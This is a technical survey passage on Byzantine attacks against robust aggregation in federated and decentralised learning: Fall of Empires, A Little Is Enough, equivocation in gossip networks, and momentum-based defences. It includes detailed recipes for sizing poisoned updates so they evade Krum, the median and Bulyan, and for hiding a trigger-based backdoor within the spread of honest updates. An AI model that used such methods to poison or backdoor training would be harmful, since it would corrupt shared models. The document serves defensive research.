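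For 25 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, the condition is |gₖ| < 0.29σ. The theorem as stated covers noise of any shape, but it fails for some distributions. Suppose an honest value is 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1, which satisfies the condition. But 12 attackers cannot make the median negative, because they cannot push it below the smallest honest value, and no honest value is negative. The proof works if σ is instead the average standard deviation within a sample of honest updates, which rare large values affect much less.

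For ordinary bell-shaped noise, the theorem is too cautious. The smallest of 13 such values is on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attack succeeds against much larger gradients than the theorem requires. It also doesn't need nearly half of the clients. With 5 attackers among 25, the median becomes the eighth smallest of the 20 honest values, which is still below the honest mean on average:

| Byzantine clients out of 25 | What the median returns | The expected median is negative if the gradient is below |
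|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12th smallest of 24 honest values | 0.05σ |
| 5 | 8th smallest of 20 | 0.31σ |
| 8 | 5th smallest of 17 | 0.62σ |
| 12 | Smallest of 13 | 1.67σ |

These figures assume a coordinate with a positive gradient whose sign the attacker knows. An attacker that infers the sign from the honest mean will sometimes get it wrong when the gradient is small, and then it pushes the median in the right direction.

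gₖ shrinks during training but σ does not, so every row's condition eventually holds, and the median becomes easier to reverse as the model approaches a good solution.

### Making Krum choose a copy

Against Krum, the attacker has to give a false update a lower score than every honest one. Sending identical copies of the false update helps, because the copies are one another's neighbours at distance zero.

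In another example from Xie and colleagues, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine clients all send −0.1. The honest mean is 0.217, so ε is about 0.46. Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 = 4 nearest neighbours. For a Byzantine client, two of them are copies at distance zero and the other two are the honest values 0 and 0.02:

0 + 0 + 0.1² + 0.12² = 0.0244

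The best honest score belongs to the client that sends 0, whose nearest neighbours are 0.02 and the three copies:

0.02² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.0304

Krum returns −0.1. If the attackers had used ε = 10 and sent −2.17, each copy would have scored about 9.5, and Krum would have selected the honest value 0.14, which would have had the lowest score, 0.106.

The second theorem gives conditions under which this happens with vectors of any dimension. It again takes the largest number of attackers that the rule permits, n = 2f + 3, and assumes that:

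- no honest update is farther from the honest mean than the length of the honest mean itself;
- any two honest updates are at least ε‖v̄‖ apart;
- n − f > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

The proof compares the two kinds of score. A Byzantine client has f − 1 identical copies, which is two fewer than the number of neighbours Krum counts, so only two honest neighbours add to its score. By the first assumption, an honest update has length at most 2‖v̄‖, which puts it at most (2 + ε)‖v̄‖ from a copy. The Byzantine score is therefore at most

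2(ε + 2)² · ‖v̄‖²

An honest client has no copies. All of its n − f − 2 neighbours, honest or Byzantine, are at least ε‖v̄‖ away, so its score is at least

(n − f − 2) · ε² · ‖v̄‖²

The Byzantine score stays fixed as the number of clients grows, while the honest score rises. Under the third assumption, the honest score is higher than the Byzantine score, so Krum returns −ε · v̄, and its expected output is −ε · g.

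At ε = 0.5, the theorem needs more than 52 honest clients, or at least 103 in total. At ε = 0.1, it needs more than 884 honest clients, or at least 1,767 in total. Xie and colleagues' experiment has 14 honest clients, for which the inequality holds only if ε is above about 1.38, so the theorem covers none of the values of ε at which their attack succeeded.

The gap arises because the proof treats every honest distance as the smallest allowed. The proof's first assumption also limits it to fairly clean gradients. With independent noise and 14 honest clients, an honest update typically satisfies that assumption only if the noise has at most about 1.1 times the gradient's length. Near convergence the noise far exceeds this limit, and the attack gets easier because a short reversed mean is then closer to the honest updates than they are to each other.

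We can estimate the strength up to which Krum selects the Byzantine copies by comparing average squared distances. With 25 clients, 11 of them Byzantine, the limit is about 2.2 if the typical noise is as long as the gradient. It rises to 6.8 if the noise is three times as long, and to 10.7 if it is ten times as long. If the noise is shorter than 0.3 times the gradient, Krum rejects the copies at every positive strength.

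### Why the two rules need different strengths

A coordinate-wise median uses only the order of the values to pick the middle one, so the attacker loses nothing by moving a false value farther out. A large ε puts that value beyond all the honest values in most coordinates. Krum uses squared distances, so it rejects the copies when ε is large.

A small ε can also work against the median when the attackers make up nearly half the clients. With 12 copies of one value and 13 honest values, the median equals the copied value whenever at least one honest value lies on each side of it. The attackers can therefore set the median anywhere within the honest range. In the five-number example, two clients that both send −0.05 (ε = 0.5) produce a median of −0.05. If both send −1 (ε = 10), the median is −0.1, and increasing ε further does not change it.

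Xie and colleagues confirmed much of this on CIFAR-10. They trained a network with four convolutional layers on 25 clients, each of which used 50 images per round. The attack began only after training had made some progress, and each round the attacker replaced a newly chosen random set of honest gradients. The results, averaged over ten runs, take the form of training curves:

| Rule | Byzantine clients | Strength | Result |
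|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 12 of 25 | 0.1 and 10 | Training fails |
| | | 0 | Training stalls |
| | | −10 | Training succeeds |
| Krum | 11 of 25 | 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | Training fails |
| | | 10 | Training succeeds |

At strength 0, the attackers send only zeros. The median is then zero in every coordinate where the honest values have mixed signs, and it moves the model only where all 13 have the same sign. If the noise is symmetric, this still meets the new definition of tolerance, even though the model has stopped learning. At strength −10, the false updates point in the right direction, and the median limits how far they can move the model.

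The results for Krum also explain why earlier tests missed the problem. Blanchard and colleagues had tried an omniscient attacker that sends the reversed gradient, but they made the gradient so large that Krum detects it. Yin and colleagues had tested the median with clients that train on false labels. Xie and colleagues think these clients' gradients very likely fall on both sides of the honest ones and partly cancel out.

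### Against a plain average, and with fewer attackers

Plain averaging withstands the weak version of the attack. As with sign flipping, the average keeps its direction as long as ε is below (n − f)/f. With 11 attackers among 25 clients and ε = 0.1, the average step is still 0.52 times the honest step, while Krum takes a small step backwards.

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, measured the difference with 5 Byzantine clients out of 20, which makes the critical strength 3. They tested one strength on each side of it. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all clients draw from the same data. Clients send a single gradient per round in the first three columns of results, while in the last three they train for 50 steps and send the total change in their model.

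| Rule | One gradient: no attack | ε = 0.5 | ε = 100 | 50 steps: no attack | ε = 0.5 | ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.4 | 81.2 | 10.0 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 10.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 78.8 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 80.7 | 66.4 | 65.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.1 | 51.3 | 35.0 | 80.8 | 73.4 | 61.1 |
| Krum | 67.5 | 58.2 | 50.6 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.3 |

At ε = 0.5 with single gradients, the average loses about one point and the median loses 34, so the server would have done better with no defence. At ε = 100, the average falls to the level of random guessing. An attacker that knows the rule can choose the ε that works best against it, and later attacks automate this search.

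Krum's results with 50 local steps fit the distance argument well, since the weak attack lowers its accuracy by 17 points and the strong one doesn't lower it at all. With single gradients, the strong attack also lowers Krum's accuracy by 17 points. Distance does not explain this, because Krum should never select copies that are so far away.

When just one client out of 20 sent −0.5 times the honest mean, Krum and two rules based on the geometric median lost about 10% of their accuracy. Differences between the clients' data make the weak attack much more damaging. When Li and colleagues gave the clients very different mixtures of classes, the trimmed mean's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 10.0% at ε = 0.5, while the plain average's fell only from 81.2% to 79.4%.

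*SWB-DM* (Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues, September 2026), a small study, points the same way. It tested Krum on CIFAR-10 with ten clients per round and a setting that allowed for two Byzantine ones. Krum reached 51.15% accuracy under A Little Is Enough but only 10.00% under a version of Fall of Empires in which the false updates match the honest ones in length. Training lasted just ten rounds. The server drew the ten clients at random from 20, of which four were Byzantine, so some rounds probably had three or four attackers. The clients also sent whole models instead of gradients, so if Krum selects an attacker's model even once, that model replaces the shared one.

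Saranraj and colleagues also tested Bulyan, which Xie and colleagues had suspected of sharing Krum's flaw because its first stage is Krum. Under both attacks, Bulyan reached about 52% with 11 participating clients and two expected attackers, which exactly meets its requirement of n ≥ 4f + 3, but dropped to 10.00% with three expected attackers.

### Bringing the honest updates closer together

Researchers continued to use distance bounds after the inner-product definition appeared. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, call a rule robust if its expected squared distance from the honest mean is at most a constant times (f/n) · ρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. In 2026, Bareilles and colleagues still measured robustness by how accurately a rule estimates the honest mean.

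A distance bound can protect the aggregate's direction if the honest updates are close enough together, because r in the earlier argument then falls below the length of the gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues reduce the spread by averaging random groups of s updates before applying the rule. This divides the variance by s, but one attacker corrupts its whole group's average, so the Byzantine share can grow by a factor of s.

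Momentum, which also helped majority voting on signs, reduces the noise without that cost. Karimireddy and colleagues describe Fall of Empires as adding a small, consistent bias that is hard to detect in any one round but builds up over time, whereas honest noise largely cancels. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) have each honest client send a running average of its gradients. With a momentum coefficient of 0.99, this is

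mₜ = 0.99 · mₜ₋₁ + 0.01 · gₜ

where gₜ is the client's gradient in round t. They prove that, given enough rounds and a suitable coefficient, training can make the expected squared gradient as small as desired for any f < n/2. The result covers the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a variant of Krum, and it assumes that all honest clients draw from the same data. More momentum brings the honest updates closer to one another, but it also makes them reflect older gradients, so the coefficient has to balance the two effects.

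A momentum coefficient of 0.99 eventually reduces independent noise by a factor of about 14, so noise that starts at ten times the length of a steady gradient falls to about 0.7 times that length. By the same estimate as before, this is enough for Krum with 5 attackers among 25 clients, which rejects the reversed mean at every strength once the noise is below 0.8 times the gradient's length. With 11 attackers, the noise has to fall below 0.3 times the gradient's length, which would require a coefficient of about 0.999 and a gradient that changes little over a thousand rounds.

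Farhadkhani and colleagues tested momentum on CIFAR-10 with 5 Byzantine clients out of 25, over 2,500 rounds and five repetitions. With a momentum coefficient of 0.99, the robust rules reached accuracies similar to those of training without an attack, whether the Byzantine clients used Fall of Empires, A Little Is Enough, sign flipping or false labels.

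## A Little Is Enough: small shifts hidden in the spread of honest updates

Sign flipping and Fall of Empires push the model backwards, while A Little Is Enough (ALIE) pushes it in a direction that has little to do with the gradient. Every Byzantine client sends v̄ + z · σ, the honest mean shifted by z times the honest spread in each coordinate. Some versions subtract z · σ instead, which works equally well if the honest values are symmetric around their mean.

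Earlier attacks and defences assumed that an attacker has to change at least one parameter by a large amount. Baruch and colleagues change nearly all the parameters by a little. Suppose that in one coordinate the honest updates have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Most honest values then fall between −2 and 2, so a false value of 1.1 (z = 1) does not stand out, although it is eleven times the mean. Baruch and colleagues argue that when honest clients disagree this much, a rule that removes outliers can remove honest updates and keep the false ones.

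### The largest safe shift

Many robust rules find the median in each coordinate and discard the values far from it. If the attackers all send the same value and it is the median, the rule keeps every copy because each is at distance zero. Baruch and colleagues therefore ask how far that value can be from the honest mean and still be the median.

Suppose all f Byzantine clients send the same high value. It is the median if the attackers and the honest clients above them together form a majority, so the number of honest clients that must lie farther out is

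s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, call these clients "supporters", since they make the false value look moderate.

The attackers cannot choose how many supporters they get, but they can predict the number if the honest values follow a normal distribution. Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below its mean plus z standard deviations. Of the n − f honest clients, about (n − f) · (1 − Φ(z)) then lie above the false value. Requiring this to be at least s gives

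Φ(z) ≤ (n − f − s) / (n − f)

and the largest z that satisfies the inequality is the largest safe shift.

This formula appears in two forms. An early version of the paper uses (n − s)/n. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, quotes it with n − f in place of n, and Özfatura and colleagues also use that form. The early version's worked example has 24 attackers among 50 clients, so two supporters are enough. The first form gives 48/50 = 0.96 and z ≈ 1.75, while the second gives 24/26 ≈ 0.92 and z ≈ 1.43.

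The second count is the right one, because only the 26 honest clients can be supporters. At z = 1.75, an average of only 26 × 0.04 ≈ 1 honest client lies above the false value, and the attackers need two. Even z = 1.43 is optimistic, because it gives them two supporters only on average. If the noise is normal, they get at least two in about 60% of coordinates at z = 1.43 and 28% at z = 1.75. To get at least two in 90% of coordinates, they would have to lower z to about 1.07.

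The limit drops quickly when there are fewer attackers:

| Byzantine clients | Supporters needed | Largest z, dividing by n − f | Largest z, dividing by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 50 | 2 of 26 honest clients | 1.43 | 1.75 |
| 12 of 51 | 14 of 39 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 12 of 27 (Bulyan's second stage) | 2 of 15 | 1.11 | 1.45 |

The main experiments used 51 clients, with 12 attackers in one case and about 10 in the other, and strengths of 1.5 and 1. Baruch and colleagues justify 1.5 with the 50-client example, which has twice as many attackers. With 12 attackers, the false value needs 14 supporters to be the median of all 51 values. On average, only 6 of the 39 honest values lie beyond one standard deviation, and fewer than 3 beyond 1.5. The false value is therefore rarely the median at these strengths, so the formula does not explain why the attack worked.

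Bulyan's first stage selects n − 2f = 27 of the 51 updates. If all 12 false updates are among them, the attackers' share rises from 24% to 44%. By the formula, they then need only two supporters, which raises the limit to about 1.1. The second stage averages the n − 4f = 3 values nearest the median, so whenever the false value is the median, all three are copies of it and the output equals the false value.

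### Why Krum selects the false update

Bulyan's first stage uses Krum in these experiments, so the argument depends on Krum selecting the false updates. The false update contains little sampling noise because it starts from the honest mean, like the reversed mean in Fall of Empires. The attacker also chooses the size of the shift.

We can compare the scores approximately. Let S be the total variance of an honest update, the sum of its variances over all coordinates. If the clients' noise is independent, the average squared distances are:

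- between two honest updates, 2S;
- between a false update and an honest one, (1 + z²) · S;
- between two false updates, 0.

With n = 51 and f = 12, Krum adds up the squared distances to the 37 nearest neighbours. At z = 1, a Byzantine client has 11 copies at distance zero and 26 other neighbours at a squared distance of 2S, for a score of 52S. An honest client has all 37 neighbours at 2S, for a score of 74S. Krum therefore selects the false update. This calculation is approximate because it replaces every squared distance with its average and assumes the honest mean contains no noise.

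Below z = 1, the false update is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other, so its Krum score would be low even without copies. This agrees with Baruch and colleagues' observation that a single client sending the false update is enough against Krum. The other corrupted clients are useful mainly for estimating the mean and the spread. With 12 copies among 51 clients, the approximation predicts that Krum selects the false update up to z ≈ 1.36.

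### The experiments

Baruch and colleagues first measured how much of a shift the training itself can stand. They shifted the parameters of every client by the same number of standard deviations, with plain averaging at the server. The tasks were MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. The networks were small, with about 80,000 and one million parameters. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, in percent:

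| Task | z = 0 | z = 0.5 | z = 1 | z = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

On CIFAR-10, a shift of half a standard deviation more than halves accuracy. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to their difficulty. Clients agree quickly on which way to move for an easy task like MNIST, so their updates vary little, and a shift measured in standard deviations is small too.

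Next they let 20% of the 51 clients attack CIFAR-10 training at z = 1 and compared four rules. The trimmed mean here is the version that averages the n − 2f values nearest the median. We can estimate how far each rule's output moves from the honest mean in a typical coordinate, assuming ten attackers and normal noise:

| Rule | Estimated shift of the output | Measured drop in accuracy | Accuracy left |
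|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2σ | 28% | About 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | About 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | About 29% |
| Krum | 1σ | 66% | About 20% |

The drops are relative to the undisturbed 59.6%. The server would have done best with no defence, because a plain average dilutes the ten false updates with 41 honest ones. Krum outputs a false update undiluted, so its result is almost the same as the 20.9% in the first experiment, where every client had moved by one standard deviation.

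The trimmed mean fails even though the false value is not the median. The ten false values pull the median about 0.3σ above the honest mean, which leaves them roughly 0.7σ from the median. Only about 20 honest values are closer to it. The rule keeps the 31 values nearest the median, so it keeps most or all of the ten false ones and discards low honest values instead.

The ranking was the same on MNIST with 12 attackers and z = 1.5, but the estimates do not explain it. At that strength, a false update's Krum score should be about 85S, higher than an honest update's 74S, and the trimmed mean should reject most of the false values. Yet Krum chose the false updates and did worst, and the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging. The noise in real updates is evidently less independent and less close to normal than the calculation assumes.

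Krum lost 33% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at z = 1 with only 5% of clients corrupted. With 10% corrupted, all the defences except plain averaging degraded badly.

A server cannot exploit this by returning to the plain average, because one client with an enormous update can still control the average. Baruch and colleagues suggest a hybrid attack in which one corrupted client sends such an update and the others send the small shift. The hybrid would work whichever rule the server uses.

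An attacker can also hide a backdoor within the spread of honest updates, which makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choosing on certain inputs. The attacker trains the model on these inputs with a penalty for distance from the honest mean, measured in units of the honest spread, and then clips every parameter to within z · σ of that mean. With 12 of 51 clients and z = 0.2, Baruch and colleagues trained the model to assign any image with a bright 5 × 5 square in its top left corner to class 0. On MNIST, the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of such images against the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, and accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it worked on 81% to 95% of such images, but accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points. Against plain averaging, it worked on only 37% on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10, although a stronger version (z = 1) reached 100%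 on MNIST.

The NeurIPS reviewers liked the central idea but found the evidence narrow. One called the experiments "oversimplified" because they tested a few models on small datasets with a single arrangement of clients. That reviewer also objected to the claim that the attack beats all existing defences, because DRACO, a 2018 method in which several clients compute the same gradients, makes no assumptions about what attackers send. However, DRACO needs a server that controls which data each client uses, so it suits a data centre better than a network of private phones. Another reviewer asked whether the result was nearly a tautology, since the earlier guarantees had never covered honest updates with so much variance.

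### How small shifts add up

A shift of 0.2σ would be almost harmless in one round, but it does damage when repeated. In a plain average of 51 clients, ten of them attacking at z = 1, the remaining sampling noise is about 0.13σ per round, not much smaller than the shift. Over 100 rounds, however, the shift adds up to 20σ, while the noise adds up to only about 1.3σ because it partly cancels. Both totals are multiplied by the learning rate.

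The shift keeps a similar direction from round to round without the attacker having to coordinate it. Standard deviations are never negative, so z · σ pushes every parameter upwards in every round, and the pattern of large and small deviations changes slowly. Özfatura and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the shifts of consecutive rounds averaged 0.94 over 6,250 rounds on CIFAR-10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they reversed the sign of the shift in every other round without changing its size, training with the trimmed mean converged normally.

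The model does not drift for ever, because the honest gradients push back as it moves away from a good solution. Take a loss of (μ/2) · x², which has its minimum at x = 0 and a gradient of μx, where μ measures how steeply the loss curves. If the attackers add a constant Δ to the aggregate, the model settles where

μx + Δ = 0, so x = −Δ/μ

and the loss there is Δ²/(2μ). More training does not reduce it, and the flatter the loss, the larger the remaining error.

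Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule without memory can avoid this kind of error. Their theorem covers every method whose output stays the same if the clients' identities are shuffled in each round, including the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median. If there are enough attackers, there is always a problem on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

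(f/n) · S/μ

where S is now an upper limit on the total variance of an honest gradient. The number of attackers required grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The formula has the same form as the example above, with a hidden shift of about √((f/n) · S). A rule that treats each round separately has no way to tell such a shift from the ordinary noise of honest clients.

### Whether the attack needs omniscience

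Baruch and colleagues present ALIE as the first non-omniscient attack on distributed learning, because attackers can estimate v̄ and σ from their own clients' updates when their data resemble everyone else's. The paper's algorithm takes only the corrupted clients' parameters as input.

This requires enough corrupted clients. Baruch and colleagues say they must be a "representative portion" of the clients. A NeurIPS reviewer asked what that meant and noted that the paper's evaluation section didn't make clear whether the 12 attackers had seen the honest updates. If they had, the reviewer wrote, nothing in the experiments would support the claim. The NeurIPS meta-review, a summary of the referees' discussion, also included a request for a clearer threat model.

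With 12 corrupted clients, the attackers' estimate of the mean is typically off by σ/√12 ≈ 0.29σ in each coordinate, and their estimate of the spread by about a fifth. The false value can still be the median at a shift of 0.36σ, so an error of 0.29σ would often make the attackers misjudge a carefully chosen shift. The error matters less against Krum, where it adds about S/12 to each squared distance between a false update and an honest one. This raises the false score from 52S to 54S, still far below 74S. The error also varies from round to round and partly cancels, while the shift does not. With only two corrupted clients, the error in the mean would be 0.7σ and the estimated spread would be almost useless.

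Later benchmarks avoid the problem by giving the attacker the honest updates. Özfatura and colleagues describe ALIE as an omniscient attack. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), the attackers see all messages between the honest clients and the server, and compute σ from the honest clients' vectors. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) uses the mean and standard deviation of the current round's honest messages. The attacker in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) also searches for the best attack strength in every round, while other benchmarks fix z in advance, at quite different values.

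The original attack is a practical threat to systems whose clients have similar data, because an intruder needs only the machines it has taken over. If clients hold different kinds of data, the corrupted clients' updates may be a poor guide to the honest mean or spread, and the attacker would need to see the honest updates themselves. The benchmark version assumes the attacker can see them, so a defence that survives it has withstood a better-informed attacker than the one in the original.

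### Client-side momentum

ALIE hides small shifts within the spread of honest updates, and these shifts do damage because they persist over many rounds. Client-side momentum, in which each honest client sends a running average of its gradients, counters both the concealment and the persistence. If the noise is independent from round to round, a momentum coefficient of β eventually multiplies the honest spread by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)). The spread shrinks by a factor of 4.4 with β = 0.9 and 14 with β = 0.99.

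If the attacker keeps sending a shift as large as the original spread, its false update at β = 0.99 lies 14 standard deviations from the honest mean in every coordinate, and any reasonable rule rejects it. If it measures the smaller spread and scales the shift down to match, as attackers in the later benchmarks do, it stays hidden but pushes the model only a fourteenth as hard. In the example with the loss (μ/2) · x², the remaining error is proportional to Δ², so it becomes about 200 times smaller.

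The clients have to apply the momentum before sending their updates. If the server applies it to the aggregate instead, the robust rule still receives updates with all their noise, and false updates are as hard to distinguish from honest ones as they were without momentum. Under a plain average, the two arrangements would give the same result.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that client momentum removes the error floor. Combined with a suitable robust rule, it brings the average squared gradient over T rounds down to the order of

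√((S/T) · (1/n + f/n))

which approaches zero as training gets longer. The clients have to use more momentum in longer runs, so that the variance of what they send also approaches zero. This does not contradict the theorem about rules without memory, because a running average ties each client's updates together across rounds. It does depend on the same clients staying Byzantine throughout. If the attacker could corrupt a different set of clients in every round, as Xie and colleagues allow, the error floor would apply to every algorithm, with or without momentum.

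Karimireddy and colleagues propose combining momentum with centered clipping, the server version of the clipping described earlier for gossip, with the previous round's aggregate as the anchor. Their proof for this rule requires that at most 10% of the clients be Byzantine, whereas the 2022 result of Farhadkhani and colleagues for the older rules allows any Byzantine minority.

The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them using ALIE. Without momentum, every robust rule lost significant accuracy. Momentum improved nearly all of them, and with it centered clipping came close to the accuracy of training without an attack. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021) reports a much broader test, with two attacks, six defences and 736 configurations,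 each repeated five times. Whenever an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%, client momentum raised it again, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%.

Researchers have since looked for ways to reduce the honest variance further. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* applies momentum twice and tests this with 8 Byzantine clients out of 20. The version with a separate variance-reduction step kept the variance of the honest messages low even after the model had converged, when gradients are smallest and a hidden shift does the most harm. An earlier variance-reduction method also converged quickly, but its results fluctuated heavily under attack.

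Momentum only removes noise that averages out over time. If clients hold different data, their running averages settle on different gradients. Suppose that in one coordinate the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the clients' true gradients differ by a standard deviation of 3. The spread of honest updates is then √(100 + 9) ≈ 10.4. With β = 0.99, the noise falls to about 0.7, but the spread falls only to about 3.1. The attacker can therefore still hide a shift almost a third as large as before, rather than the fourteenth it would be limited to if the clients' true gradients were the same.

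Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, cite this drift between clients as a reason to put momentum back at the server. They add that client momentum requires every device to keep its running average between rounds, which is awkward for phones and sensors that take part only occasionally. But server momentum speeds up training without making the robust rule more accurate, and their analysis confirms that the system's resilience depends on the rule alone. They tested sign flipping, Fall of Empires and two other attacks, but not ALIE, the attack that client momentum was meant to stop.

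Momentum also helps the attacker by making the shifts of consecutive rounds even more alike. Özfatura and colleagues found that their cosine similarity rises with β, from 0.995 at β = 0.9 to 0.999 at β = 0.99. Each shift is weaker, but almost none of it cancels. Centered clipping is also vulnerable because it measures every update from the previous aggregate, which an informed attacker can work out. Their attack places the false update close to that point, so that the server does not clip it, and shifts it at right angles to the direction the model has been moving. It lowered the accuracy of centered clipping and other robust rules by up to 33%, even though the honest clients were using momentum.

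## Why sending different updates to different clients makes the attacker stronger

A server limits the attacker regardless of its aggregation rule, because it sends every client the same aggregate. A false update can push the shared model in a bad direction, but the honest clients still compute their next gradients at the same point. Each Byzantine client can also send only one vector per round, which the server compares with all the honest updates.

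Without a server, each client applies the aggregation rule to the vectors its neighbours send. A Byzantine client can therefore equivocate, sending each neighbour a different vector fitted to that neighbour's model. This can keep honest clients from agreeing. Suppose two honest clients hold the numbers 2 and 10. Any single number sent to both pulls at least one of them towards the other, but sending a number below 2 to the first and a number above 10 to the second drives them apart. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues point out in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2023) that once the models have drifted apart, each client's gradient is computed on a different model and is useless to the others.

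Honest clients could try to catch an equivocator by comparing what they received, but this takes extra messages and may not reveal who lied. Suppose client Q received a 7 from client Z, and client P tells Q that Z sent it a 5. Either Z equivocated or P is lying, and Q can't tell which.

### Byzantine weight instead of a head count

The fraction f/n describes the attacker well when there is a server. Without a server, the guarantees in He et al. and Gaucher et al. depend instead on b, the largest Byzantine weight around any honest client.

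Clients often set their weights by the Metropolis–Hastings method. Each one announces how many neighbours it has, and two neighbours with dᵢ and dⱼ neighbours give each other the weight 1/(max(dᵢ, dⱼ) + 1). A Byzantine client can lie about its number, but taking the maximum means that no lie can raise its weight above 1/(dᵢ + 1). Even so, the lie can be worth a lot. In each of these networks, one client out of 100 is Byzantine:

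| Network | Honest clients linked to the attacker | Weight each of them gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (everyone linked to everyone) | 99 | 0.01 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.33 |
| Ring of 99 honest clients, all linked to a Byzantine hub that reports 99 neighbours | 99 | 0.01 |
| The same network, but the hub reports 3 neighbours | 99 | 0.25 |

In the last case, the same attacker supplies a quarter of every honest client's new model and can send each client a different update. The Byzantine weight reduces to f/n only in a complete network with equal weights.

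Earlier work on sparse networks required at least f + 1 paths between any two honest clients, so that f attackers could not block or corrupt them all. He et al. object that path counts cannot easily account for weights and do not yield guarantees for a finite number of rounds.

The same Byzantine weight does more damage where the honest clients have few links to each other, so the weight alone does not determine the damage either.

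### Two worlds that look the same

He and colleagues prove this with two groups of honest clients, A and B. Say that each group has 50 members, all linked to one another, and that a single link joins the groups. One Byzantine client has a link to each group. Every honest client holds either 0 or 1, and the task is for all of them to learn the average of the honest values. Everyone in A holds 0. Now compare two possible worlds:

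- In World 1, everyone in B also holds 0, so the true average is 0. The Byzantine client pretends to belong to another group of 50 clients who all hold 1.
- In World 2, everyone in B holds 1, so the true average is 0.5. The Byzantine client pretends to belong to a group of 50 clients who all hold 0.

In both worlds, the clients in A see one link to a group that holds 0 and one link to a group that holds 1. The Byzantine client can run the honest algorithm for all its invented clients, so it sends the same messages in one world that the real group B sends in the other. More rounds of communication don't help, because the additional messages are also identical in both worlds.

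The clients in A must therefore end up with the same value a in both worlds. Their error is |a| in World 1 and |a − 0.5| in World 2, and

|a| + |a − 0.5| ≥ 0.5

so in at least one world they are wrong by 0.25 or more. Since A contains half of the honest clients, the average error over all honest clients is then at least 0.125. Making the groups larger does not reduce it.

The attacker here is one of 101 clients and has two links, while the honest clients have 2,451 among themselves. Against a server, it would achieve very little, since the lower bound on the robustness coefficient κ would be about 0.01.

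This proof depends more on the narrow connection between the groups than on equivocation, because the Byzantine client can tell A and B the same thing. It also depends on the clients in A not knowing who exists beyond their two outside links. If they had a list of all genuine clients and could check signatures, they would find 50 signed values from B and only one from the Byzantine client.

The same dilemma arises in training even when nobody attacks. Lie He and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a network of this shape, in which one group had only images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9. The geometric median and the trimmed mean reached about 50% accuracy in the first group because they discarded the one model arriving from the other group as an outlier, and with it everything that model contained about the other five digits. Discarding the outlier is correct in World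 1 but harmful in World 2. ClippedGossip, which shortens differences instead of discarding them, did about as well as plain gossip.

### Algebraic connectivity and the breakdown point

Gaucher and colleagues measure how well the honest clients are linked by the algebraic connectivity of their network, written μ₂. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, the matrix with −wᵢⱼ in row i and column j for two different clients and the total weight of client i's links on the diagonal. Only honest clients and the links between them count. An equivalent definition is

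μ₂ = the minimum of Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ xᵢ²

where the upper sum runs over the links, the lower sum runs over the clients, and the minimum is over all ways of giving the clients numbers xᵢ that average zero and are not all zero. If the network consists of two groups with few links between them, we can give one group +1 and the other −1. Almost all the differences in the upper sum are then zero, so μ₂ is small. If the network falls into separate pieces, μ₂ is zero. Without attackers, a gossip step of size η multiplies the squared disagreement between clients by at most 1 − ημ₂, so a larger μ₂ guarantees faster agreement.

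Their theorem concerns whether communication helps at all. A communication algorithm is r-robust if it leaves the honest models, on average, with at most r times their original squared distance from the original honest mean. Communication is useful only if r is below 1. The theorem states that if

2b ≥ μ₂

then for every algorithm there is a network with that connectivity and Byzantine weight on which the algorithm is not r-robust for any r < 1. Any general guarantee in terms of these two quantities therefore needs a Byzantine weight below μ₂/2. For 100 honest clients and links of weight 1, this gives:

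| Honest network | μ₂ | Byzantine weight must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 50 |
| Two groups of 50, each client with 10 links to the other group | 20 | 10 |
| Two groups of 50 joined by one link | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Ring | 0.004 | 0.002 |

In the last two networks, a single Byzantine neighbour, with weight 1, is already far over the limit.

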